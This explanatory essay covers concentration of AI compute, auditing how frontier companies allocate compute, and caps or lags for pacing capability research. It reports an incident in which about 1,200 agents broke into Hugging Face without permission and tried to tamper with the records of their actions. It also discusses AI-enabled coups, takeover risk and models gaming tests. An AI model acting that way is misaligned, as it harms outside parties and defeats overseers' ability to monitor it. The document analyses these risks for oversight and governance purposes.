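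A few companies control the compute at the frontier, but not most of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute used less than half of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The rest did other work, such as recommending videos and running smaller companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20%. If their compute grew a third faster than the world's, a combined share of 20% would double in two and a half years.

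### A lead can grow before others respond

Leads in AI have been short so far. Using its index of general capability, Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. If everyone else is only four months behind, it is hard to see how one company could gain lasting power over them.

The advantage of a four-month lead depends on the speed of progress, though. Suppose a company fully automates its research, and a rival with the same number of chips follows the same path four months later. At the recent pace, with software doubling in efficiency every 4.5 months, the leader's software starts out about 1.9 times as efficient as the rival's. The table applies the standard growth model to the three values of r from the earlier table, where r measures the returns to research effort.

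| r | Leader's advantage at full automation | After 14 months | After 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1.9 times | 4.5 times | 17 times |
| 1.00 | 1.9 times | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.70 | 1.9 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |

The rival stays four months behind, but in the first row its position still worsens because the leader gets more and more done in four months. An advantage of 4.5 times is like having 4.5 times the rival's chips for running AI researchers, which is large but probably not overwhelming. The jump to 17 times in another three months is the least reliable number in the table, since it assumes that neither long training runs nor a shortage of experiments slows progress.

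The gap in months could also change. Epoch AI notes that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost, which could shrink the gap. But the competitor still has to learn the answer. One way is distillation, in which a developer queries a model enormous numbers of times to train another one. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules, and Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation. A company that kept its best model for its own research would stop competitors from learning from it this way.

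The four-month figure probably understates the lead that matters here, because it compares released models, and companies use their new systems internally first. The lag also varies by skill. In hacking, which could be especially useful to someone seeking an advantage, open models trail by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Downloading a model doesn't supply the chips to run it. A university with the same model as a frontier company but a thousandth of the inference compute could run a thousandth as many AI researchers. Open models spread knowledge and make it harder for one company to keep an ability to itself, which Chan and colleagues count among the things that could preserve checks on power, but they don't spread research capacity to the same extent.

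The premise is more convincing about institutions than about rivals. Another frontier company might catch up in a few months by copying a method or improving on it. A legislature has to find out what has happened, agree on a response and staff an agency, and Chan and colleagues note that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish. Even if progress took the 17 months they calculate to become ten times as fast, a law that took two years would come too late. If progress continued at its present pace, the law would still arrive after several generations of models, but it would be more likely to be relevant.

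### People with no say bear the results

An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 shows how work inside one company can harm outsiders who had no say in it. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 internal agents a set of hacking tests to complete separately. The agents communicated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

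Control over compute would matter more if AI research were fully automated. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Societies would have to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession about new weapons, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. A system that follows its instructions perfectly could still help whoever gives those instructions to take power, so they reject the common view that everything depends on whether AI systems do what their developers intend.

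Chan and colleagues argue that the checks courts, competitors, legislatures and foreign governments place on one another "work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others". A group with secret access to a much better system could, for example, use it to find out how best to persuade key officials. In the longer run, automating the work of the state could mean that seizing power requires fewer people's cooperation. For this, Chan and colleagues cite *AI-enabled coups* (2025) by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, which examines how a small group could use AI to take over a country. Many attempts to seize power have failed because enough soldiers refused to fire or enough officials refused to carry out orders. AI systems doing the same jobs would refuse only if someone had built them to.

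This is a risk from governments as well as companies. A company that leads in AI research would still be far from controlling a country, and the evidence that it could get there is mostly theoretical. It would have to put its systems into an army or a civil service, or use them to defeat people who still control weapons, courts and electricity. Chan and colleagues also give several reasons for doubt. AI may surpass people in mathematics or hacking long before it does so in general, which would give everyone time to react, and new technologies would still need slow experiments and supply chains. Better AI could also help defenders more than attackers. But a company could gain a great deal of political influence without taking over a country if governments, armies and other businesses came to depend on its systems.

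O'Sullivan (2025) challenges this whole way of thinking in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, arguing that executives who warn about superintelligence while racing to build it are engaged in "politics masked as predictions". In O'Sullivan's account, they present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that helps justify huge investment, little regulation and concentrated authority. This also draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance. Governments then set up bodies to study extreme future risks while labour protections fall out of date.

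A company that convinces politicians that someone will inevitably build superintelligence has a strong argument for being the one to build it. The claim that compute will decide the future also helps sell chips, data centres and shares. These interests are a reason to give less weight to companies' forecasts about themselves, including the passages in Anthropic's filing about its own importance.

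But a forecast can be convenient for the person making it and still be right. O'Sullivan was writing in December 2025, and the companies have since published measurements of how much of their research AI now does. The companies have an interest in those figures too, but the figures cover work that has already happened. More importantly, people can accept the argument about compute without believing that superintelligence is inevitable or that its builders deserve special authority. If a few executives direct an increasingly powerful research workforce, that is a reason to want more outside control over them. This is much closer to O'Sullivan's own position. The criticism does apply to versions of the argument in which present harms are trivial or the companies are the natural guardians of everyone else's interests.

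People can't demand a say in something they don't know about. Piper (2026) argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that the public doesn't realise the leading companies intend AI to do most AI development, with people reading AI-written reports. Piper is convinced that people would try to stop this if they understood it. That is a guess about public opinion, but the companies have stated the plan openly, and no electorate has voted on it.

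### A company with less compute but better methods

One objection to the argument that control over compute matters so much is that Anthropic has grown quickly with less compute than OpenAI. At the end of 2025, it had about 70% of OpenAI's data-centre capacity, according to an internal OpenAI memo that Epoch AI cites, and its cloud bill for the year was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's. Anthropic's annualised revenue still rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

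Better software can make up for a modest shortage of chips. A company with 70% of its rival's compute can run as many AI researchers as the rival if its models are 1.43 times as efficient, a gain that takes a little over two months at the recent pace of software progress. A company with a tenth of the compute would need models ten times as efficient, which takes about 15 months. A lead of a few months in methods is possible, but a 15-month lead would be extraordinary when open models are four months behind the frontier. This calculation covers only the number of AI researchers. If their experiments have to grow with frontier training runs, better algorithms won't make up for the missing chips.

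Anthropic then used its success to get more compute. In 2026 it rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. SpaceX, which develops competing models, could have used the chips itself. Anthropic's compute was therefore partly a result of its lead rather than the original cause of it. The number of chips a company has is a poor guide to whether it currently has the best model, but a company with good methods still needs chips on a large scale, and suppliers can refuse to provide them.

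### A feedback loop that fades

If r were 0.7 instead, chips would still provide research labour, and the same few executives would still direct it. But a leader's advantage would shrink, as in the last row of the table, and other companies and governments would have more time to respond.

Control over compute would then raise problems familiar from other concentrated industries. A few companies might charge too much, favour their own products or have too much influence over politicians. Competition law and ordinary regulation could deal with some of this, imperfectly, and nobody would need emergency powers. The most extreme claims about coups would be much weaker, because they depend on one group pulling far ahead.

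But who gets new chips might matter even more. As software progress slowed, a company would have to rely more on adding hardware to stay ahead. The companies' ranking over several years would depend on chip supply, electricity and the money to pay for them. So if the feedback loop weakened, there would still be a case for treating compute as a political matter, but no longer for thinking that governments have only months to act.

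### How much, whose and for what

How much compute exists, who holds it, and what they use it for are separate questions, and much confusion comes from treating them as one. Each answer can change without the others. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, which could have happened without any change in each company's share or how it used its compute. When SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, Anthropic took control of its daily use, but the total amount of compute stayed the same. SpaceX still owns the chips, so both companies can be said to hold them.

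How compute is used can change fastest. If Anthropic stopped serving customers and gave their share of compute to research, its research compute could rise by up to half without new chips or a new owner. But it would lose the revenue that pays for the chips, so it is unlikely to go that far. Smaller shifts are easy, as OpenAI showed when it quickly moved research compute to coding models.

A policy can therefore address one question while leaving the others unresolved or making them harder to resolve. Limiting the production of new chips would restrain total compute but protect the companies that already have the most. Dividing the existing chips among twenty companies would reduce concentration, but if all twenty used them to automate research, progress might be just as fast and harder to supervise. Requiring a company to do more safety research would change how it uses its chips without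 giving anyone else access to them.

Outsiders know least about how AI companies use their compute. Epoch AI can estimate the world's total compute from chip sales and OpenAI's portion from the electrical capacity of its data centres. But the public learned how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024 only because journalists saw documents meant for investors, and Anthropic published figures on its own spending because it wanted to sell shares.

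## Disclosing and auditing how companies use their compute

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals, wants frontier companies to report how they use their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and to let independent auditors check the reports. It calls this verified compute allocation disclosure, or VCAD. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company would do it. Dean and Larsen's larger aim is pacing, or deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. Disclosure wouldn't delay anything by itself, but it would give governments and the public a figure to argue about and let a company that promised to slow down show that it had.

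### From a log of every job to a published report

The company starts by logging every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records who or what started the job, which chips it used and for how long. For a research job, the log also contains the code and datasets. For a customer's request, it records which model was used, the number of tokens and whether the company later trains on the exchange. It also includes the text of the exchange, unless the company has agreed not to keep it.

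Because AI agents now start much of the work, the log also links each research job to the agent that launched it and to any jobs it launched in turn. If a researcher gives an agent one instruction, the agent might run hundreds of experiments. The links let an auditor trace all of them back to one project.

Next, the company converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-hours. This conversion can greatly change research's share of the compute. Suppose a company uses 50,000 of Google's TPUv7s for research and 100,000 H100s for customers. Research uses a third of the chips, but if each TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100s, it uses about 53% of the compute. A different measure of chip speed would give a different share, so Dean and Larsen want each report to include the conversion ratios.

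AI classifiers and staff then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes AI more capable as capability research, even if it also makes AI safer. This includes running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training models, and using models internally for any of these purposes.

The company also estimates how much compute was idle because chips were spare, out of service or newly installed. An inflated estimate could hide unrecorded work, so auditors need to check it as carefully as the other figures. Dean and Larsen give an illustrative example of the result.

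| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers, where the company later trains on the exchange | 2% |
| Serving customers, all other use | 19% |
| Systems that check for misuse | 4% |
| Research that does little or nothing for capability | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Serving customers takes 21% of the compute, but 2 percentage points of that feed back into training. Dean and Larsen add those 2 points to the 64%, which brings capability research to 66% of all compute, or 71% of the compute in use if idle chips are excluded. The example is broadly in line with the split that Downing reported from Anthropic's share filing.

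Each report would also explain the method, list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and estimate the error. It would describe perhaps 30 projects that the company labels as something other than capability research, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of the compute under those labels really went to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If the fraction were only 2%, the chance would be about 45%, but over five reports it would rise to 95%. Readers would still have to recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

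### Work that is hard to classify

Computing jobs are hardest to classify where safety research and capability research overlap. For example, a method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably makes the model both less likely to do something harmful and easier to sell.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that experts can apply consistently, that companies can't escape by relabelling their work, and that covers enough activity that limiting it should slow AI progress substantially. They don't try to measure how much each project contributes to capability. Counting everything a company does as capability research would meet all three conditions, but they think a narrower definition may be worth the trouble, because companies could then use their remaining compute for safety, and because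 outside access to AI spreads power and information. In doubtful cases they would rather count too much than too little, and they ignore work that uses hardly any compute.

But if a government capped capability research and counted safety projects that also raised capability, those projects would have to compete with ordinary capability research for the same chips, and they would often lose. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, committing to fixed shares before anyone knows how well safety research will work does little harm unless that research also raises capability. So a fixed rule is most likely to be a mistake for the projects that are hardest to classify.

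Requiring companies to publish their research might make some of the classification unnecessary. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests making companies spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish all the results and most of the code. A company that used this compute for capability research would bear the whole cost but share the benefits with its competitors. The minimum could start at about 5%, low enough that misuse would do little harm, and later rise to 25%. But researchers might avoid using the company's newest methods in work they had to publish, which would make their findings less relevant to its newest models.

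The share of compute that customers use is a poor guide to how valuable their use is for research. In the example, the company would have served those customers anyway, so it gets the training data almost free. The 2% might include thousands of exchanges in which expert programmers correct the model's mistakes. The AI Futures Project would prefer companies to stop training on customer data and to stop buying data that AI has generated elsewhere. An auditor could check compliance with a ban more easily than estimate the data's value, but companies would lose a way of improving their products.

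### How accurate the audits could be

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. Once a limit depended on the figures, companies would have a strong incentive to make their capability research look small. Dean and Larsen worry mainly about research run on compute outside the company and research put in the wrong category. Either could happen without anyone deliberately lying. For example, a manager who gets more chips for projects labelled as safety research will find it easy to believe that a project qualifies.

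Dean and Larsen estimate that with further measures, auditors could hold the error to about 6% even under strong pressure. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, it hardly matters in the example, because a true figure of 72% would lead to the same conclusions as 66%. But if the company had promised to keep capability research to 20%, the true figure could be 26%, or 30% more than promised. A tighter limit therefore requires a more accurate audit. The estimate also comes from a proposal that Dean and Larsen published in a hurry, and in the version on the AI Futures Project's blog they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

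Auditors couldn't verify how a company uses its compute from the company's own report alone. The AI Futures Project proposes giving them the same access as a privileged employee, so that they could compare the report with the work it describes.

Physical measurements could also help auditors check what companies disclose. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things people could verify now or in the near future. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether the electric current flowing into a GPU shows what kind of work it is doing. Software that had learned only the patterns of idle chips and inference flagged at least 99.9% of the periods in which the GPU was training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce more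 than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the readings.

Kimpson's method can distinguish training from inference, but not safety research from capability research. Auditors would still have to make that second distinction from code and records. Rival states might also need more to rely on than company-wide shares of compute, as *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues.

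### Whether slowing AI always requires these records

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost every form of pacing short of switching off the chips depends on these disclosures. Even a rule that looks unrelated to compute, such as a requirement for better safeguards, has to stop companies that don't comply from training or using new models. A company could evade the rule by continuing in secret on chips that nobody was monitoring, so auditors would have to verify that it uses the chips they can see as it claims and that it has no others.

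A ban on using the newest models for AI research inside the company might not require VCAD. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, prefers this approach to moving compute away from capability research, according to Lifland and Dean (2026), *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. In one version, a company could use only models that it finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would need to know which model ran on each chip and check that the company wasn't using newer models for its research through its own products or another company's. As Lifland says, that takes a complete log. But if the rule banned all internal use of a new model, nobody would have to decide which projects count as capability research.

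Large training runs may be easier still to police, because they occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Inspectors might notice an unapproved one without accounting for every job. Lifland replies that delaying training isn't enough, because researchers would go on improving their methods in the meantime. The result is a software overhang, a stock of unused improvements that a company can apply all at once when it is allowed to train again. If software kept doubling in efficiency every 4.5 months, a company that waited nine months would start its run with methods four times as efficient. The gain would probably be smaller, since researchers learn a good deal from training runs. Other countries might also steal the methods before anyone used them. Preventing an overhang means limiting research, and auditors can't verify such a limit without records of that research.

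A limit on the supply of new chips is a clearer exception to Lifland's argument. Governments could enforce it with records of sales and deliveries, without knowing how buyers used the chips. But it would do little to restrain a company that could automate its research on the chips it already had.

Outsiders could also test a company's internal models at regular intervals to see how fast the models were improving. Testers would find out about a breach only after the company had made the progress, and the company might train its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect such training.

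The AI Futures Project also accepts that heavy penalties and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to enforce a rule on compute. Many employees now know what their company is working on, but fewer will if AI takes over the research. Whistleblowing would then become a less reliable check just as the research became more important to monitor.

Lifland's argument is therefore convincing for a complete inventory of chips and a log of what runs on them. It is weaker for sorting all the work into capability research and everything else, which only some rules require. Lifland also accepts that enforcement doesn't strictly depend on publishing the share of compute each category uses. The main argument for publishing the shares is that people other than the companies and their auditors should be able to see them.

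### What companies already have to report

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the framework has to cover risks from the internal use of models, including a model getting around human oversight. Developers also send the state regular summaries of how they assess those risks, but they don't have to reveal how they divide their compute.

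Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first add VCAD to their SB 53 frameworks. They want VCAD moved as soon as possible to financial disclosures, or to a law with penalties heavy enough to deter false reports. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which Anthropic spent on compute about every half hour in the first half of 2026. Personal liability might matter more. Dean and Larsen expect chief executives and boards to check the figures much more carefully if they could get into serious trouble for publishing false ones.

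New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories report on the risks of their most advanced models and document how much compute they used to train each one. These per-model figures don't measure how much of a company's compute goes to running AI researchers.

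Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that American and European rules focus on models that companies release to outside users. A model used only inside the company may fall outside the legal definitions. A one-time assessment can miss later changes to the model, and regulators may not know enough to ask the right questions. These gaps matter more as research becomes automated, because a company may get the most research out of a model it never releases.

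The newest commitments are also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check. If the standards covered records of compute use, the accord could introduce much of VCAD without a new law.

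Anthropic already publishes some of this information in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives a snapshot of how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates compute. The company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, so that they can monitor these measures and report incidents. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that legislation include auditing and embedded evaluators of this kind, as Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Until legislation does so, Anthropic can withdraw the evaluators' access at any time.

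### Other measures of AI R&D automation

A report on compute shows what a company uses its chips for, but not how much of the research AI does or whether anyone checks it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics that together would show more. They also judge how much a company could lose by sharing each one.

| Metric | What a company or outside researcher would record | Main weakness | Sensitivity |
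|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research tests | How well AI does research tasks alone | Tests are tidier than real research | Low |
| 2. Comparison with people | Results of AI, people and mixed teams on the same tasks | Depends on the people and tasks chosen | Low to moderate |
| 3. Sabotage drills | Share of staged sabotage by AI that the company's checks catch | Doesn't show whether AI would try it unprompted | Low to moderate |
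| 4. Misalignment tests | AI's tendency to deceive, sabotage or cheat | Models increasingly recognise tests | Low to moderate |
| 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Causes are hard to separate | Low to moderate |
| 6. Staff surveys | How much faster researchers think AI makes them | Subjective | Low |
| 7. Major decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run | Staff may understate it | High |
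| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on research and on directing or reviewing AI | Time is not output | Low to moderate |
| 9. Faults in AI's work | Share of outputs with faults, by level of human review | Faults can be hard to define or find | Moderate to high |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | AI may hide them | Moderate to high |
| 11. Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Changes for many other reasons | Moderate to high |
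| 12. Distribution of compute | Compute for training, experiments, internal use and customers | Companies may use different categories | High |
| 13. Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | Also rises with larger training runs | Moderate |
| 14. Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Practice may differ from the rules | Moderate to high |

The distribution of compute is the metric closest to VCAD, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues would use it to look for signs that a company is handing more of its own work to AI. This is probably happening if internal inference grows faster than inference for customers, while growth in both could simply mean that the company is getting bigger. VCAD sorts work by its purpose, so it counts coding agents that help with capability research in the same total as a training run. Companies could serve both aims with little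 extra effort by reporting internal inference as a separate figure.

Capital share is easier to calculate because companies already keep the accounts. A company that spends $4 billion on research compute and $1 billion on researchers and everything else its research needs has a capital share of 80%. If its compute bill rises to $9 billion and its other research costs stay the same, the share becomes 90%. The rise could mean that AI has taken over more of the research, or just that the company has started a larger training run. The distribution of compute would help show which.

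No metric is much use alone. If AI took a larger part in major decisions and its work also contained more faults, that would be more worrying than either change by itself. The OpenAI incident, in which the 1,200 agents tried to tamper with records of their actions, shows why a company would want to count subversion incidents as well as measure productivity.

Most of the metrics record automation that has already happened, and they could miss the most important change. AI might do nearly all the tasks in a project while progress still depended on people to choose its direction. Automating that last task could speed up research dramatically but would barely change the metrics. A legal limit based on them would therefore need a wide margin.

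### Trade secrets, cost and the independence of auditors

How a company divides its compute is a commercial secret. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate the distribution of compute as highly sensitive, and in 2024 many frontier companies stopped revealing how much they used for the main stage of training. A rival that learned a company had doubled its capability research might do the same. Dean and Larsen hope for the opposite, a "race to the top" in which companies slow down because they can see that others have.

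VCAD's categories are broad enough to protect most companies' plans. For example, they would probably have hidden OpenAI's shift of chips away from its Astra-class models, protecting the company's plans but keeping an important safety decision from the public. Auditors could see more detail in confidence. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments could set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive metrics and perhaps release only industry-wide totals. With so few frontier companies, though, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn something about the others.

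Technical methods may reduce how much auditors need to see. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a meeting in May 2026 at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to models or data centres. Zero-knowledge proofs, for instance, let a company prove a fact about a computation without revealing anything else about it. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems as auditors because people can erase an AI's memory after the audit. These methods are better at proving that a particular computation took place than at judging its purpose, so human auditors would probably still need to read some confidential research.

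Cost is a weaker objection. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of tokens. Anthropic spent that much on compute about every 12 minutes in the first half of 2026. Logging every job would add to the cost, but companies already track compute closely to control their spending and plan data centres. Small developers would find the expense harder to bear, which is a good reason to apply the duty only to frontier companies.

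The same inquiry shows why independence is harder to secure. OpenAI, the company under investigation, paid for METR's tokens. An auditor that needs a company's money and permission to do its work has a reason to avoid offending it, though this doesn't mean that METR's findings were biased. Financial auditors' clients also pay them, and the law deals with that conflict by regulating who may do the job. In 2026, California's legislature passed SB 813, a bill under which the state would certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, so the system might arrive too late to oversee the change it is most needed for.

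Governments could move faster by paying or appointing the auditors themselves, but this would give them influence over companies' research. IFP, a Washington think tank that supports more transparency about automated research, warns against creating a regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse. VCAD has an advantage here over rules based on an expert's opinion of how dangerous a company is. The AI Futures Project argues that corruption is easier to catch when a rule depends on compute, because anyone with access to the records can repeat the calculation. The hours used on each chip can be checked this way, but the decision to call a project safety research is harder to check, and an official could use that decision to favour or punish a company.

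## Capping the compute spent on making AI more capable

Once auditors can check how a company divides its compute, a government can limit how much goes to each use. Most proposals would restrict capability research and let the company use the rest of its chips for customers or safety research. Such a limit would be one form of pacing. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that the term became popular in Washington and San Francisco before anyone had settled what it means. Some measures called pacing would delay dangerous AI by days, and others by perhaps a year.

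### From the open letter to Amodei's essays

Much of the current debate goes back to *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), an open letter signed by 1,386 employees of frontier companies. They warned that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. One signatory added that pacing would work only if it was international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

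Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for companies to slow down. He thought AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The break-in at Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

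The evidence for a sudden acceleration is mixed. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests showed its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, but that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up as of August.

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so safety researchers would have had little to study. Researchers have plenty to study in today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of safety research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democracies would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

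In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined American legislation that would require outside testing, embedded evaluators, and a risk assessment whenever a company began to train a frontier model or use a new one internally. Companies could not use a significantly more capable new model for capability research for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend that wait. The purpose is to prevent a chain of AI systems building their own successors without any human involvement or understanding. The last part of the outline covers pacing itself.

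Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and thinks people can build it safely. Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Their disagreement about how long safety research will take matters more than any disagreement about mechanisms. Domestic rules might provide a good part of the time needed if it is a year or two, but if it is ten years, they can only provide enough time to arrange something larger.

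### A pause, floors, a lag or a ceiling on risk

Shortly after the open letter, the AI Futures Project described four ways in which the American government could slow its own companies.

A temporary pause is the easiest option to enforce. A company could use its compute only to serve customers, so auditors would only need to check that nothing else was running. The AI Futures Project regards this as a stopgap. Engineers could still find more efficient ways to run existing models, and a company that saw the pause coming could generate a large stock of training data in advance. A strict pause would also stop safety research that needs chips. Exempting it would bring back the problem of deciding what counts as safety research.

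A longer-lasting rule would set minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes. That leaves 5% for everything else, including capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that the published safety research would advance capability as much as another 5% of compute spent on capability research, so the company would have the equivalent of 10%. A cap on capability research could leave it with the same amount, but minimum shares also determine where the freed compute goes. Under a cap alone, the company would have a strong incentive to sell nearly all of that compute to customers instead of using it for safety research.

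The government could instead control which models do the research. A nine-month lag, for example, would prevent a company from using its newest models for AI research. A lag slows a company most when new models are much better researchers than old ones, which is also when progress is most dangerous. If AI contributes little to research, the lag barely slows the company, so people who doubt that AI research will speed itself up have less reason to object. Companies would probably release new models to the public before using them for research, giving society more time to adjust. A lag would also delay a model's opportunity to sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims.

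In November, Lifland and Dean judged a cap to be about as good as a lag, or slightly better. Ideally, they would combine the two, because a cap slows a company immediately and a lag does more in the long term.

The most ambitious option would have the government directly cap the risk that a company's operations cause an existential catastrophe, for example at 1% a month. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate that risk for a coming period. For comparison, American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure condition to one in a billion per flight hour.

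The AI Futures Project derived the 1% ceiling from an example with three frontier companies, in which regulation reduces the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. If each company ran an independent 1% risk every month for 18 months, the combined risk would be about 42%. But rules that slowed progress would lengthen the dangerous period. Over 30 months, the ceiling would have to be about 0.6% to keep the combined risk at 40%.

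A ceiling on risk has an advantage over a cap, which treats all capability research alike. Under a risk ceiling, a company could earn permission to go faster by making its work safer, for example by withdrawing a model it had caught misbehaving or choosing a less efficient design that people can understand. In the summer, the AI Futures Project thought a risk ceiling would be the best system if regulators could run it well.

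By November it was recommending against relying on such a system for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Assessors would have to rely on contestable judgements while companies pressed them to approve, and officials could use that discretion to favour a company. Even assessors who could perfectly predict the harm from using a model might miss other dangers, such as the theft of the company's methods.

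Westover therefore wants cruder rules at first. These could include a six-month lag, a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research, or a limit on research compute equal to 10% of what companies spend on compute at the end of 2026. Crude rules are easier to apply but will sometimes block harmless work, which is justified only if the danger is as close as Westover believes.

### How much time a cap buys

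Dean and Larsen estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the time to put a more durable system in place. In their example of a looser limit, capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and customers' share rises from about a fifth to about half.

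An equation from Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, helps to explain where such estimates come from:

pace of capability growth = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

Here K is the company's total compute and x is the share used for capability research, so xK is the compute used for that research. F is the current level of capability, and φ(F) (phi of F) is how productive research is with models at that level. The exponent ε (epsilon) describes how strongly the pace depends on compute. Halving the compute halves the pace if ε is 1, but leaves about 71% of it if ε is 1/2, as Gan assumes.

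Suppose a cap reduces the research share from 66% to 20%. Research compute then falls to about 30% of its previous level. If ε is 1/2, the company keeps about 55% of its previous pace, which is the square root of 30%. If ε is 0.3, it keeps about 70%. How well a cap would work therefore depends partly on whether good researchers can make up for scarce experiments, which is still unresolved.

The company would also keep buying chips. Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. At that rate, total compute would be 3.3 times as large after about ten months, and 20% of it would equal 66% of the original amount. Research would then be faster than when the cap began, because the models doing it would have improved.

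After those ten months, the company always has as much research compute as it would have had about ten months earlier without the cap. In Gan's model, a permanent 20% cap therefore delays any level of capability by at most about ten months, whatever the value of ε. The table shows how the delay builds up when ε is 1/2.

| Time to reach a given capability without a cap | Time with a 20% cap | Delay |
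|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9.7 months | 3.7 months |
| 12 months | 17.9 months | 5.9 months |
| 18 months | 25.3 months | 7.3 months |
| 36 months | 45.3 months | 9.3 months |

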